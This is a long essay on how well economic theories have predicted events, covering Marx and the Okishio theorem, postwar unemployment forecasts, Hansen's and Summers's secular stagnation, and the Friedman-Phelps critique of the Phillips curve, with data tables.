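In 1961 the Japanese economist Nobuo Okishio asked why capitalists would adopt machines that reduce their profits. He proved that if a new technique is profitable at current prices and real wages stay the same, the economy-wide rate of profit will be higher once every firm has adopted the technique and prices have settled.

An economy that produces only grain shows why. Suppose a harvest of 100 bushels requires 40 bushels for seed and animal feed and 40 for wages. Farmers advance 80 bushels and earn 20, a profit rate of 25%. A new method uses more animals and fewer workers, so the same harvest requires 55 bushels for seed and feed and 20 for wages. Farmers adopt it because they now advance only 75 bushels and earn 25, a profit rate of 33%. The ratio of c to v has risen from 1 to 2.75, as Marx expected, but the profit rate has risen too.

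If workers then win a 50% wage rise, wages cost 30 bushels, and farmers earn 15 bushels on costs of 85, or about 18%. The profit rate is lower than at the start, but higher wages caused the fall, since the old method would now cost 100 bushels and earn nothing. Marx had called it absurd, except in unusual cases, to explain falling profits by rising wages, but under Okishio's assumptions that is the only explanation left.

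Anwar Shaikh, a Marxist economist, replied in 1978 that Okishio had misunderstood how firms choose machines. Suppose a firm with a capital of 100 has annual costs of 80 and sales of 100, so that it earns 20%. A plant costing 200 would cut its annual costs to 70. Its return would fall to 15%, but in a price war it could sell the same output for 75 and survive while its rivals went bankrupt. If every firm reasons this way, the average rate of profit falls. But an owner who can earn 20% has little reason to accept 15% unless she expects a rival to build the plant first.

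Another reply is that the theorem's assumptions do not hold. Rotta and Kumar point out that real wages rise as countries develop, and that a growing part of capital goes into activities such as finance and trade, which by Marx's definition produce no surplus value. Both observations are correct, and they allow the profit rate to fall. But the fall then comes from higher wages and the growth of finance and trade, not from the mechanism Marx described.

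Li, Gu and Liang tested Okishio's theorem in a preliminary conference paper, *The Empirical Relevance of the Okishio Theorem*, using data on American non-financial corporations from 1947 to 2018. After controlling for real wages, they found that the steady rise in capital per worker raised the average rate of profit in the long run, as the theorem implies. The result covers only one country, and the effects of wages and capital per worker are hard to separate when both grow together for seventy years.

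### Measured profit rates

Marx treated the falling rate of profit as a known fact that economists since Adam Smith had failed to explain. Allen's reconstruction suggests that the rate did not fall in Britain, the economy Marx knew best. The rate of return on capital rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to over 20% in the mid-nineteenth, then stayed roughly level until the First World War.

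Later estimates disagree, partly because economists define profit and capital differently:

| Estimate | Coverage | Profit divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen | Britain, late 18th century to 1913 | Capital stock | Doubled by mid-century, then level |
| Li and colleagues | US non-financial corporations, 1947–2018 | Firms' net worth | Slightly down until the 1990s, slightly up since |
| Basu and colleagues, as Rotta and Kumar report them | World, 1960–2019 | Capital stock | Down |
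| Rotta and Kumar | 43 countries, 2000–2014 | All capital | Slightly down, not statistically significant |
| Rotta and Kumar | 43 countries, 2000–2014 | Productive capital only | Down, statistically significant |

Rotta and Kumar provide the closest test of Marx's reasoning, because they measure his own ratios. They call capital productive if it is used in activities that create surplus value, which excludes finance, trade, real estate and government. Between 2000 and 2014 the ratio of surplus value to wages rose by 12.4%, while the ratio of total capital to wages rose slightly more, by 16.8%, as Marx expected. The profit rate on all capital peaked at 13.7% just before the financial crisis of 2008 and stood at 12.7% in 2014. With only fifteen annual observations, they cannot rule out that the downward trend is due to chance, and they say the period is too short to reveal a general tendency.

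The fall in profit rates over time is clear when they are measured on productive capital alone. Across countries, however, richer countries have lower profit rates on all capital, but roughly the same rates as poor countries on productive capital. A Marxist who wants to show that profits fall with development would therefore use productive capital for the history and all capital for the comparison between countries. The world estimates since 1960 give some support to a long decline, but the British and American figures give little. Marx's prediction is compatible with all of these figures because he qualified it by referring to long periods and certain circumstances.

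### Where revolutions happened

Marx derived revolution mainly from the way capitalism reorganises work. He argued that large firms absorb small ones and production brings together ever more workers, whom factory life leaves "disciplined, united, organised". Eventually private ownership no longer fits production on this scale, and the workers take over. Marx wrote in *Capital* that this would happen "with the inexorability of a law of Nature", and a footnote repeats the *Manifesto*'s claim that the fall of the bourgeoisie, the owning class, and the victory of the workers are "equally inevitable". In his theory, falling profits also contribute by causing crises, but he does not mention them in the same chapter.

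Marx gave no date for the revolution, but his argument implies that the conditions for it would mature first where industry was most advanced. In 1867 that meant Britain, with Germany, France and the United States behind it. In 1847 Engels had predicted that revolution would break out in those four countries at about the same time. The *Manifesto* focused chiefly on Germany, predicting that a middle-class revolution there would lead immediately to a workers' revolution.

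No workers' revolution has lasted in any of those countries. Parisian workers held their city for two months in 1871. Germany came closest in November 1918, when sailors and workers' councils brought down the Kaiser. But the leaders of the Social Democrats, a party shaped by Marx's ideas, chose parliamentary elections and put down the communist rising that followed. The lasting revolutions took place in Russia in 1917, Yugoslavia at the end of the Second World War, China in 1949, Cuba in 1959 and Vietnam, where industry was small and most people, or a very large minority, worked the land. Industrial East Germany became communist because the Soviet army occupied it.

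Marx had also predicted that the change to socialism would be much quicker and less violent than the rise of capitalism, because a mass of people would be taking property from a few owners who already ran production on a large scale. In Russia, millions died in the civil war and in the later drive to force peasants onto collective farms. A defender can fairly say that Marx's condition, an economy already organised into large units, did not hold in Russia, which had few large factories and tens of millions of peasants with their own land. It did hold in Britain and the United States, where no revolution happened.

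### Repairs to the theory and Popper's charge

Some Marxists recognised the problem before 1900. Eduard Bernstein, a German Social Democrat and close associate of Engels, argued in articles from 1896 and a book in 1899 that the evidence contradicted Marx's predictions. He said that workers were better off, small firms were surviving, the number of property owners was growing, and crises were not becoming worse. He concluded that socialists should seek gradual reform through parliament. Rosa Luxemburg answered that capitalism had only postponed its contradictions. The party condemned Bernstein's views, although many of its leaders were already following his advice in practice.

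Lenin kept Marx's prediction of revolution but changed his account of capitalism. In a pamphlet on imperialism written in 1916, he argued that giant banks and monopolies in the rich countries now invested their surplus capital abroad. Their exceptional profits from poor countries let them buy off the better-paid part of the working class at home. This explained why British workers did not revolt, and suggested that capitalism might break first where it was weak.

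Lenin's theory does not fit the evidence very well. If colonial profits paid for rising wages, workers in countries without colonies should have missed out. But wages rose quickly before 1914 in Sweden, which had almost no empire, while workers in Portugal were poor despite its large African colonies. The theory's claim that a worker's country matters more than Marx thought has better support. Rotta and Kumar cite estimates that in 2008 almost all Germans had incomes above the world average, while only the top 5% of Indians did. This gap makes it hard to imagine an international rising of workers with a common interest.

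Popper used this history to accuse Marxists of giving up science. He thought that Marx's early predictions were testable and that events had falsified them. In his view, Marx's followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree, which made the theory irrefutable. Bernstein does not fit this description, since he accepted the refutations. The charge better fits Marxists who added a new explanation after each failed prediction and never said what would count against the enlarged theory.

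Marxists have replied that some revisions to the theory came before the events. In 1881 Marx wrote to the Russian revolutionary Vera Zasulich that *Capital*'s account of historical inevitability applied only to Western Europe, and a year later he and Engels suggested that a Russian revolution might set off one in the West. The sociologist Michael Burawoy (1990) argued that Marxism had grown as Lakatos thought a healthy research programme should, by making new predictions that came true. His best example is Leon Trotsky's 1906 claim that workers might take power in backward Russia before they did so in the advanced countries.

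Trotsky's prediction is impressive, and it shows that Popper's charge was too sweeping. But Trotsky also wrote that the Russian workers would inevitably be crushed unless workers elsewhere in Europe came to their aid. No such aid came, and the Soviet state lasted until 1991. The suggestion that a Russian revolution would spread to the West also proved wrong.

A different reply is that Marx was not forecasting. *The Unmaking of Marx's Capital*, by Andrew Kliman and his co-authors, argues that Heinrich misreads the law of the falling rate of profit as a prediction of what must happen, when Marx meant it to explain what does happen. If this is right, a period in which the rate of profit does not fall does not refute Marx. But the law then can't be used to predict that the rate will fall, or that capitalism will break down as a result.

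### Crises and large firms

Marx's forecast that crises would recur has held up well. Many leading economists of his time, following David Ricardo, denied that an economy could produce too much of everything at once and treated slumps as accidents, whereas Marx thought capitalism generated them. Financial crises followed in 1857, 1866 and 1873 and have continued since, with the worst slump beginning in 1929 and another severe one in 2008. In the short run, a forecaster could have done almost as well by extrapolating from Britain's crises of 1825, 1837 and 1847 and predicting one about every ten years. The *Manifesto* also predicted that each crisis would threaten capitalism more than the last, which was roughly right up to the 1930s but has not been since.

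It is less clear that his theory explains the crises. In a passage that Monthly Review quotes, Marx wrote that the falling rate of profit leads to a conflict that requires "periodic crises" to overcome it. In this theory, a slump bankrupts firms and makes their machinery cheap, which restores profits for the survivors. Heinrich doubts that the falling rate of profit explains crises at all, and non-Marxist economists attribute them to credit, expectations or changes in spending. The recurrence of crises supports Marx's view that capitalism is unstable but is weak evidence for his law of the falling rate of profit.

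Marx predicted the growth of large firms more accurately. "One capitalist always kills many", he wrote in 1867, when partnerships and family businesses still ran most of British industry. Within forty years a few giant companies dominated American oil, steel and tobacco. He was also right that firms would apply science systematically to production and draw every country into a world market. But he and Engels had wrongly predicted in 1848 that the shopkeepers, craftsmen and other middle classes would "perish and disappear" as industry grew. Many small businesses survived, and large firms hired so many managers, engineers and clerks that the middle class grew.

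## The depression expected after 1945 and Hansen's secular stagnation

Marx thought that capitalism produces slumps but never said how deep the next one would be. By the 1940s economists believed they could estimate this. John Maynard Keynes had argued in his *General Theory* (1936) that employment depends on total spending, and that an economy can get stuck with too little spending to employ everyone who wants work. In the first half of 1945 the American government was buying almost half of everything the country produced. Those purchases were about to fall sharply, and roughly twelve million people in the armed forces would soon be looking for civilian jobs. Many of Keynes's followers calculated that mass unemployment would return.

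### How the forecasters calculated unemployment

Suppose that before the war households spent $18 billion a year plus half of national output. A forecaster expects $15 billion of business investment after the war and $45 billion of government spending. Output equals total spending, so it must equal 18 + 15 + 45 plus half of itself, which makes it $156 billion. If every million workers produce $3 billion, this output requires 52 million workers. With a labour force of 60 million, the forecast is 8 million unemployed.

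If households spend $9 billion more than the pre-war line implies, output must equal $87 billion plus half of itself, or $174 billion, which employs 58 million and leaves 2 million unemployed. The extra spending is less than a tenth of the $96 billion that households were expected to spend, but it removes three-quarters of the unemployment. One person's spending is another's income, half of which is spent again, so $9 billion of extra consumption adds $18 billion to output. Unemployment is also the small difference between the labor force and employment, so a modest percentage error in either becomes a large percentage error in unemployment.

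Everett Hagen, an economist at the Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion, used a more detailed version of this calculation, which Hagen and Kirkpatrick (1947) describe step by step in *Forecasting Gross National Product and Employment during the Transition Period*. Hagen estimated government spending, business investment and purchases of durable goods such as cars without deriving them from income. He worked out how much of any given output would reach households after taxes. To estimate what households would spend on other goods and services, he used lines that Commerce Department staff had fitted to income and spending from 1929 to 1940, mostly Depression years.

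### Samuelson's warning

The best-known warning came from Paul Samuelson, then a young economist at MIT. In his essay for *Postwar Economic Problems* (1943), edited by Seymour Harris, he wrote that the United States could face "the greatest period of unemployment and industrial dislocation which any economy has ever faced".

Critics often quote this line without its conditions. Samuelson was describing what would follow if the war ended suddenly within six months and the government again ended its war effort as hastily as possible, demobilized the armed forces, abolished price controls and cut its deficit to 1930s levels. He said he did not expect all this to happen, because the government would probably keep some controls, taper off war production and support people's incomes.

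The war lasted more than two years longer, so strictly speaking his forecast went untested. The delay mattered because it gave households more time to save and put off purchases. But his other conditions largely came about. The armed forces shrank from 12.2 million in the first half of 1945 to 5.2 million in early 1946, most price controls ended during 1946, and the federal budget was in surplus by fiscal year 1947, a far sharper swing than Samuelson had feared.

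Samuelson repeated the warning in 1944 in *Unemployment Ahead*, an article in The New Republic, and gave a testable rule. He wrote that cuts in government spending should not exceed the growth of civilian spending by more than $10 billion in any six-month period. Between the first half of 1945 and the last quarter, government spending fell by $41 billion at an annual rate, while spending by consumers and firms rose by less than $20 billion. The excess was about twice what he thought safe, but there was no mass unemployment.

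Samuelson also wrote in the 1943 essay that the end of controls might set off a burst of price rises and speculation, which would end in a "cumulative hyperdeflation". The boom of 1946 is consistent with this forecast, but the collapse he said would follow did not come. A mild recession began in late 1948, unemployment peaked at about 8% the following year, and the economy was growing again by 1950.

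### The projections of 1945

Hagen drew up his projections just after Japan surrendered in August 1945, using the judgements of economists across the government. The table compares his figures for the first quarter of 1946 with the outcome, as reported in Michael Sapir's *Review of Economic Forecasts for the Transition Period* (1949). Sapir had worked on a similar official forecast. Spending is in billions of dollars at annual rates, and unemployment is in millions.

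| | First half of 1945 | Forecast, early 1946 | Actual, early 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government spending | 98.2 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Private investment | 5.1 | 13.3 | 23.1 |
| Consumer spending | 103.4 | 99.5 | 121.0 |
| Total output | 206.6 | 161.8 | 183.7 |
| Unemployed | 0.8 | 8.1 | 2.7 |

Hagen predicted 13% unemployment, but the actual rate was under 5%. Forecasters expected the government to halve its spending. It cut even more, but consumers and firms replaced much of the lost spending. Rising prices account for part of the gap between forecast and actual spending, because the forecast was in early 1945 prices. Even after adjusting for inflation, Hagen's projection of consumer spending was much too low.

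A forecast of no change, the usual benchmark, would have put unemployment at 0.8 million in early 1946, which was much closer than Hagen's forecast. Hagen did better on output. After adjusting for inflation, his projection for the last quarter of 1945 was about 8% too low, while the no-change forecast would have been about 15% too high. His theory correctly implied that output would fall steeply when war orders stopped, but it was wrong about how many people would be unemployed.

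Part of the reason is that people left the labour force. Hagen expected 62.8 million people to be working, serving in the military or looking for work in early 1946, but there were only 59.2 million. He had overlooked the possibility that many discharged soldiers would rest before looking for a job. He had also overlooked a tax incentive for firms to keep their workers. Until the end of 1945, firms that paid the wartime tax on excess profits could deduct wages from their profits, so keeping a worker cost them only 14.5 cents per dollar of pay. Many manufacturers therefore kept their staff while converting their factories.

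Hagen blamed these oversights and an underestimate of spending on food and other non-durable goods, but maintained that the method was sound. In his less favourable projection, unemployment was still rising in the spring of 1947, when it reached 9.3 million. Actual unemployment averaged a little over two million that year.

### The post-mortems

By the middle of 1946 Lawrence Klein, a former doctoral student of Samuelson's, was asking what had gone wrong with the forecasts. Econlib (2012) quotes him recalling that headlines the previous autumn had announced 8 million unemployed, whereas the country now had about 3 million and severe inflationary pressure. According to Sapir's summary, Klein's *A Post-Mortem on Transition Predictions of National Product* (1946) traced the error to how the forecasters had used the theory of consumption.

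During the war, people who could not buy cars or refrigerators mostly saved the money, and their spending on food and clothing stayed close to its pre-war relation to income. The forecasters assumed that this would continue while durable goods were scarce. Klein thought that households first decide how much of their income to spend and then choose what to buy, so in peacetime they would go back to spending their usual share on whatever the shops had. Actual consumer spending in the first quarter of 1946 was $121 billion. Applying the pre-war relation between income and total consumer spending to actual income gives $118.6 billion, while the forecasters' method gives $110.8 billion.

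Sapir tested Klein's explanation against two others by correcting one error in the model at a time. His results for total output, in billions of dollars, were:

| | Last quarter of 1945 | First quarter of 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 165 | 162 |
| With correct investment, government and other independent spending | 173 | 167 |
| With the correct relation of household income to output | 171 | 172 |
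| With one line for all consumer spending | 177 | 170 |
| Actual | 185 | 184 |

No single correction closes the gap, so Klein claimed too much for his, though it was the most useful for late 1945. His preferred line also rested on only eight pre-war years. In early 1946, the error in the relation between output and household income mattered slightly more, and much of it came from policy. Congress cut taxes by more than the forecasters had assumed and paid veterans more generous benefits, and the government let wages and prices rise. The forecasters had stated their policy assumptions in advance, so they could fairly attribute this part of the failure to conditions that did not hold. Sapir admits that nobody read the figures as conditional. Hagen had said his purpose was to illustrate a method, but economists, businesses and the press took the projections as plain forecasts.

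W. S. Woytinsky thought the method hopeless, and explained why in *Comments on "Forecasting Gross National Product and Employment during the Transition Period"* (1947), written with Nienstaedt and colleagues. An error of 3% in the labour force is about 2 million people. Errors of about 3% each in output, productivity and hours of work could add up to 10% of employment, or 6 million jobs. A forecast of 8 million unemployed could therefore be wrong by 8 million in either direction, which would make it useless. Woytinsky exaggerated by assuming that every error would push the same way. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel and the margin is nearer 4 million, but that is still more than the number of people out of work in early 1946.

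His second charge was that the forecasters already knew, "or believed" they knew, that a depression was coming when they fitted the lines that confirmed it. In an article of April 1947, which Cafe Hayek's *Post-war "austerity"* (2012) quotes at length, Woytinsky reviewed about thirty wartime forecasts. About half had pointed towards inflation, and nearly all of those that predicted mass unemployment came from followers of Keynes. He suspected that economists had liked the theory for its political implications, since it justified government spending.

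Woytinsky had forecast a boom himself, and he decided which of the thirty forecasts counted as correct, so his tally needs some caution. Sapir agreed that the model-builders had done worst but found hits and misses in every school. The clearest counterexample is Klein, who used Keynesian models and whose unpublished forecast of 1945 came much closer to the outcome. Woytinsky made a stronger point about extrapolation when he wrote that one can find a good fit between visitors to American national parks and car accidents in Australia. A fitted line is useful for forecasting only if the relation stays the same, and a line from the 1930s was little help in predicting what households would do after four years of saving.

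### Who expected a boom

Woytinsky listed economists who had expected inflation rather than depression, including Sumner Slichter, Richard Bissell, Edwin George and Rufus Tucker, as well as the staff of the Brookings Institution, *Fortune* magazine and the Committee for Economic Development, a business group. Woytinsky wrote that he had worked out his own reasons long before the end of the war. Consumers had put off purchases, firms had postponed investment, and both had saved up money, so goods would be scarce and sellers could sell whatever they made. Cafe Hayek's *Was Lawrence Klein Right About the Absence of a Post-War Slump* (2013) reports that Klein gave similar reasons, citing unsatisfied demand for consumer goods and the purchasing power of returning soldiers.

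Samuelson knew these arguments and answered that a family that has gone six years without a car does not then want six cars, and that people can postpone a purchase again if they see unemployment rising. These are good points, but they show only that the backlog of demand could not sustain a boom for decades. It could still have covered the first year or two.

Precedent also supported the optimists. Woytinsky wrote that the economy had been short of workers after each major war, and Samuelson conceded that rapid demobilization after 1918 had not caused a collapse. Samuelson set this precedent aside because Washington had kept spending heavily for more than a year after the Armistice, and because the First World War had disrupted American industry much less than the Second. A forecaster taking the outside view would have adjusted for these real differences while still using the earlier cases.

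Alvin Hansen, a Harvard professor who had taught both Samuelson and Hagen, was a more surprising optimist because he was famous for predicting that the American economy would stagnate. In the chapter before Samuelson's in the 1943 book, he listed several reasons why consumer spending might rise sharply, including the cashing of war bonds, a revival of consumer credit and lower taxes. He thought a "genuine and fairly prolonged postwar boom" was possible.

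### Hansen's stagnation thesis

In 1938 the United States was in a second slump before it had recovered from the first, and Hansen used his presidential address to the American Economic Association to explain why. He called this condition secular stagnation, where "secular" means long-term. He described it as "sick recoveries which die in their infancy and depressions which feed on themselves", leaving a core of unemployment that would not go away.

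Hansen argued that at full employment, households and firms save a large sum, and unless someone borrows and spends it, total spending falls short and people lose their jobs. Historically, firms had invested these savings because the economy was expanding. According to *Secular stagnation*, a history of the idea by Backhouse and Boianovsky (2016), Hansen thought three sources of this expansion were running out. Population growth was slowing, there was no new territory left to settle, and no new industry was creating as much demand for capital as railways, and then cars and electricity, had.

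Population growth matters more here than population size. In a town of 1,000 households that grows by 2% a year, builders put up 20 new houses annually. If growth slows to 1%, they need only 10, so construction falls by half even though the town is still growing. Economists call this relation the accelerator. Hansen applied it to the whole economy and concluded that investment would fall a long way unless technical progress sped up or the government spent more.

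Hansen's 1943 remarks are compatible with his thesis because they were about the years just after the war, while the thesis covered decades. According to the thesis, the old shortage of investment should have returned once the backlog of demand ran out.

### What became of the premises

The Depression did not return after 1945. Unemployment averaged about 4.5% in the 1950s, and private investment recovered from about a ninth of output in 1939 to about a sixth, its 1929 share.

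Hansen's premise about population was the first to prove wrong. American births rose from about 2.4 million a year in the mid-1930s to 4.3 million in 1957, and population growth rose from 7% in the 1930s to more than 18% in the 1950s. Like Malthus, Hansen had relied on a trend in family size that was about to change, though in his case families became larger rather than smaller.

The frontier had indeed closed, but this seems not to have mattered much. George Terborgh, an economist who worked for a federation of machinery makers, argued in *The Bogey of Economic Maturity* (1945) that the frontier had closed and population growth had slowed by the end of the nineteenth century without causing a depression. He should have qualified this, since a severe slump began in 1893, but the country then prospered for most of the next three decades. After 1945, builders found new land to develop in the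 suburbs.

Hansen's premise about innovation was doubtful even in 1938. Backhouse and Boianovsky cite later estimates that American productivity grew by 3.8% a year from 1937 to 1940, several times the rate of 2009 to 2014. Hansen, however, was concerned only with inventions that require heavy investment, which excludes new processes that save on machinery as well as labour. After the war, television, jet aircraft, plastics and a national network of motorways required a great deal of capital.

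Hansen defended his forecast in the 1950s. He called the preceding fifteen years a "laboratory experiment" that showed what private firms could do when demand was strong, and he credited that demand to the "massive fiscal powers of the federal government." On this view his forecast had been conditional, because he had said that public spending could partly fill the gap. His critics understood the condition in the same way. The Cato Institute's *The New Deal and Recovery, Part 19*, written by an opponent of Hansen's policies, concludes that the thesis called for a massive and permanent increase in government spending.

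Federal spending did grow, from about 3% of output in 1929 to 10% in 1939 and 17% in the mid-1950s. But Washington paid for most of it with taxes, and the federal debt fell from more than 100% of output in 1946 to less than 50% by 1960. Hansen's defence therefore depends on the claim that spending raises employment even when taxes cover it, which Samuelson had come round to by 1943. The reasoning is that the government spends every dollar it collects, whereas taxpayers would have saved some of it. That effect probably explains some of the post-war prosperity, but the growth in births and private investment also fits the view of the economist William Fellner, who attributed the prosperity mostly to technical progress.

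### Summers and the return of the idea

By the 1960s economists had largely stopped discussing secular stagnation. Backhouse and Boianovsky attribute this only partly to the post-war record. In the 1970s economists adopted models in which well-informed people in competitive markets plan for the future, and permanent stagnation is very hard to derive from such models.

Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary and Samuelson's nephew, revived the idea in a speech in November 2013. He wanted to explain why heavy lending before the financial crisis of 2008 had not overheated the American economy, and why the end of the crisis had not produced a strong recovery. He proposed that the natural rate of interest, the rate at which firms want to invest exactly what people save at full employment, had fallen below zero.

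Suppose that firms will invest all of a country's savings only if borrowing costs 1% a year less than inflation. When prices rise by 2% a year, the central bank can achieve this by setting its interest rate at 1%. When prices are flat, it would have to set the rate at minus 1%. It cannot go far below zero because people would hold cash instead, so spending stays too low. Klein had put Hansen's thesis in these terms in 1947, following a suggestion by the British economist A. C. Pigou. Summers, like Hansen, cited slower population growth. He added greater inequality, which raises saving; cheaper equipment; and new industries, such as software, that need little capital.

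The following years partly supported this. The US Federal Reserve kept its interest rate close to zero until the end of 2015, and inflation mostly stayed below its 2% target. But unemployment fell to 3.5% by the end of 2019. Summers could reply that low rates and public borrowing had made this possible, and he had said that strong growth in such an economy often comes from dangerous borrowing, as it did before 2008. That makes the thesis hard to test, because both a slump and a boom would be consistent with it.

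The United States ran very large deficits during the Covid pandemic, and early in 2021 Summers warned that the latest relief package was large enough to set off inflation. Inflation reached 9.1% in June 2022, and the Federal Reserve raised its rate from near zero to over 5% by the middle of 2023. Summers now thought secular stagnation was unlikely to return, mainly because governments were borrowing so much more. Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, disagreed in a 2023 public debate with Summers. Blanchard expected interest rates to fall back once inflation was under control, because ageing populations and other forces that had held them down for decades were still present.

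Neither has clearly been proved right. In 2025 Federal Reserve officials put the normal level of their interest rate at about 3%, or 1% after inflation, which is higher than their pre-pandemic estimate of 2.5% but well below the 4.25% they had expected in 2012. Japan, the country most often cited as an example of secular stagnation, raised its rate to 0.75% in December 2025, the highest for thirty years, when inflation was above its 2% target. Japan seems to have escaped stagnation if judged by its inflation, but its interest rate is still negative after inflation, which is what Summers's theory says a stagnating economy needs.

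### The mechanism or the inputs?

Summers argued that Hansen was right about the mechanism but wrong about the inputs. In his account, the forecast failed because of the baby boom and post-war investment, and the problem returned when births and investment fell again decades later. This is plausible for population. American women now have about 1.6 children each, fewer than in the 1930s, and economists generally agree that slower population growth lowers the demand for new buildings and machines.

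The rest of the mechanism is in more doubt. Hansen's argument required saving to hold up while investment fell, but Terborgh pointed out that a slower-growing population is also older, and so saves less because retired people live off their savings. Hansen also thought that low interest rates would do little to revive investment. The years from 2015 to 2019 suggest that weak demand for capital can lead to low interest rates with nearly full employment, which is much milder than the stagnation he described in 1938.

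The inflation of 2021 and 2022 is weaker evidence against Hansen than it may seem. He held that a government could end stagnation by spending enough, and Summers used the same reasoning about total spending to predict that the US government was about to spend too much. A better test would be a long period in which the United States or Japan ran roughly balanced budgets. If interest rates then stayed well above inflation and jobs remained plentiful, that would be strong evidence against Hansen's mechanism. Neither country has come close to a balanced budget since Summers gave his speech.

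## Friedman and Phelps on inflation and unemployment

The boom that surprised Samuelson and Hagen also became evidence for a rival theory. In *The Role of Monetary Policy*, his presidential address to the American Economic Association in December 1967, Friedman (1968) recalled that cheap credit after the war had led to inflation rather than the "widely heralded postwar depression". He argued that a central bank can't hold unemployment down for long. Edmund Phelps had published a more mathematical version of the argument a few months earlier. Their claim is probably the most admired forecast that economists have derived from theory.

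### The Phillips curve in the 1960s

In 1958 A. W. Phillips, of the London School of Economics, plotted the growth of British wages against unemployment from 1861 to 1957. Wages rose faster when unemployment was low, presumably because firms that struggle to find workers offer more. On the curve he fitted to the years before 1914, wages barely rose at 5% unemployment and rose by a little under 2% a year at 2.5%. The same curve fitted most of the years from 1948 to 1957. Since firms can match productivity growth with wage rises without raising prices, Phillips concluded that prices would be stable at about 2.5% unemployment.

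Samuelson and Robert Solow drew a rough American version of the Phillips curve in 1960. They estimated that stable prices required unemployment of 5% to 6%, and that lowering it to 3% would mean inflation of 4% to 5% a year. According to Gordon's *The History of the Phillips Curve*, President Kennedy's advisers treated this curve as a menu. They thought the previous administration had chosen too much unemployment, and persuaded Kennedy to propose the tax cuts that Congress passed in 1964. On this view, a government could have lower unemployment for as long as it accepted a fixed amount of extra inflation.

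### Why the trade-off should disappear

Friedman objected that Phillips had ignored the difference between money wages and real wages, which are what the money will buy. A worker who expects prices to rise by 5% needs a 5% pay rise to keep the same real wage. Friedman's example was Brazil, where people had come to expect inflation of more than 75% a year. When the government cut inflation to about 45%, wages kept rising faster than prices for a time, and unemployment rose sharply.

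When the central bank creates more money and people spend it, firms can charge more. They offer higher wages to attract workers, but prices rise faster than wages. Workers still have the old prices in mind, so they think they are better off and take the jobs. Once they notice that prices have risen, they ask for higher wages, and firms no longer gain by employing the extra workers. Unemployment returns to what Friedman called its natural rate, the level that the labour market produces when people's expectations are correct. The natural rate depends on factors such as how long people take to find vacancies and what it costs them to move. Policy can change it, but not by creating more money.

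Economists now write the argument as:

inflation = expected inflation − b(u − u*)

where u is unemployment, u* is its natural rate, and b measures how strongly inflation responds to the gap. Let b be 0.5 and u* be 5%, and suppose people expect whatever inflation was last year. If inflation starts at 2% and the government holds unemployment at 4%, inflation is 2.5% in the first year, 3% in the second and 7% in the tenth. If the government then lets unemployment go back to 5%, inflation stays at 7%. Bringing it down to 2% would take ten years of 6% unemployment. If people had gone on expecting 2% throughout, inflation would have stopped at 2.5%, as the menu implied.

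Friedman and Phelps made a conditional forecast that inflation would keep rising if a government held unemployment below its natural rate. Friedman guessed that the initial effects of higher inflation would last two to five years and that full adjustment would take a couple of decades. He also said that nobody could measure the natural rate accurately and that it would change, so he offered no figure for the United States.

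### The record to 1980

The table gives unemployment and consumer price inflation in the United States as annual averages, in per cent, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

| Year | Unemployment | Inflation | Year | Unemployment | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 1973 | 4.9 | 6.2 |
| 1966 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 1974 | 5.6 | 11.0 |
| 1967 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 1975 | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| 1968 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 1976 | 7.7 | 5.8 |
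| 1969 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 1977 | 7.1 | 6.5 |
| 1970 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 1978 | 6.1 | 7.6 |
| 1971 | 5.9 | 4.4 | 1979 | 5.8 | 11.3 |
| 1972 | 5.6 | 3.2 | 1980 | 7.1 | 13.5 |

From 1966 to 1969 unemployment barely changed, but inflation nearly doubled. Gordon (2018), in *Friedman and Phelps on the Phillips Curve*, says that Samuelson and Solow's curve would have implied steady inflation of about 3% in these years. Unemployment was also slightly higher in 1970 than in 1965, while inflation was more than three times as high, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed curve. Both years came before the price controls of 1971 and the oil crisis.

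Gordon puts later estimates of the natural rate in the mid-1960s at 5.5% to 6%. Starting from inflation of 1.6% in 1965, with u* at 5.5% and b still at 0.5, the equation gives 2.5%, 3.3%, 4.3% and 5.3% for the next four years, close to the actual figures. But economists derived those estimates partly from the acceleration of inflation. At the time they commonly put full employment at 4% unemployment, and with that figure the equation gives only 2.3% for 1969. Friedman and Phelps were right about how inflation would behave, but a forecaster who used their theory with the accepted number would have badly underestimated it.

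### How much was oil?

The equation does much worse for the 1970s. With a natural rate of 6%, it implies that inflation would have fallen from 5.5% in 1969 to about 4% in 1980, because unemployment was well above 6% for much of the decade. A natural rate of 7% raises the implied 1980 inflation rate to about 9%, which is more than four points below the actual rate.

Oil accounts for much of the difference. The price of crude roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74 and more than doubled again in 1979–80. Gordon argues that people can't quickly cut their use of oil, so they spend more on it and have less left for everything else. If wages do not fall, firms sell less and lay off workers while prices are rising. Energy's share of American spending tripled between 1972 and 1981. President Nixon's price controls also held inflation down from 1971 and added to the jump when they ended in 1974.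 Gordon and Phelps developed this theory of supply shocks only after the first shock, so it did not predict the oil crisis or the recession that came with it.

Oil cannot explain all of the inflation either. West Germany and Britain paid the same world price for oil, yet inflation peaked at about 7% in Germany in 1974 and at 24% in Britain the year after. Germany's central bank limited money growth much more strictly, although a rising currency also made German imports cheaper. In 2001 Robert Barsky and Lutz Kilian argued that loose monetary policy in the early 1970s had helped push up the price of oil. A single rise in the oil price should raise inflation only temporarily, but American inflation was still about 6% in 1976 and 1977, when unemployment was above 7%. Rising expectations of inflation are a good explanation for this.

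### The Lucas critique

Solow, James Tobin and Gordon tested Friedman's claim soon after he made it by estimating how much of expected inflation feeds through into actual inflation. They found that the share was less than one, which would allow a lasting trade-off between inflation and unemployment. For example, if only half of last year's inflation carries over, then with 4% unemployment, a 5% natural rate and b at 0.5, inflation settles at 1%.

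Thomas Sargent and Robert Lucas identified the flaw in these tests. Hall and Sargent (2017) explain in *Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Milton Friedman's Presidential Address* that earlier bursts of inflation had usually faded, so sensible people expected only part of last year's inflation to continue. The tests measured expectations formed under the old policy. If a government tried to exploit the trade-off by keeping inflation up, people would learn that inflation now lasted, and the share they expected to continue would rise to one. Gordon reports that the estimated share did rise as researchers added years of data, until those using data up to 1971 could no longer rule out a share of one.

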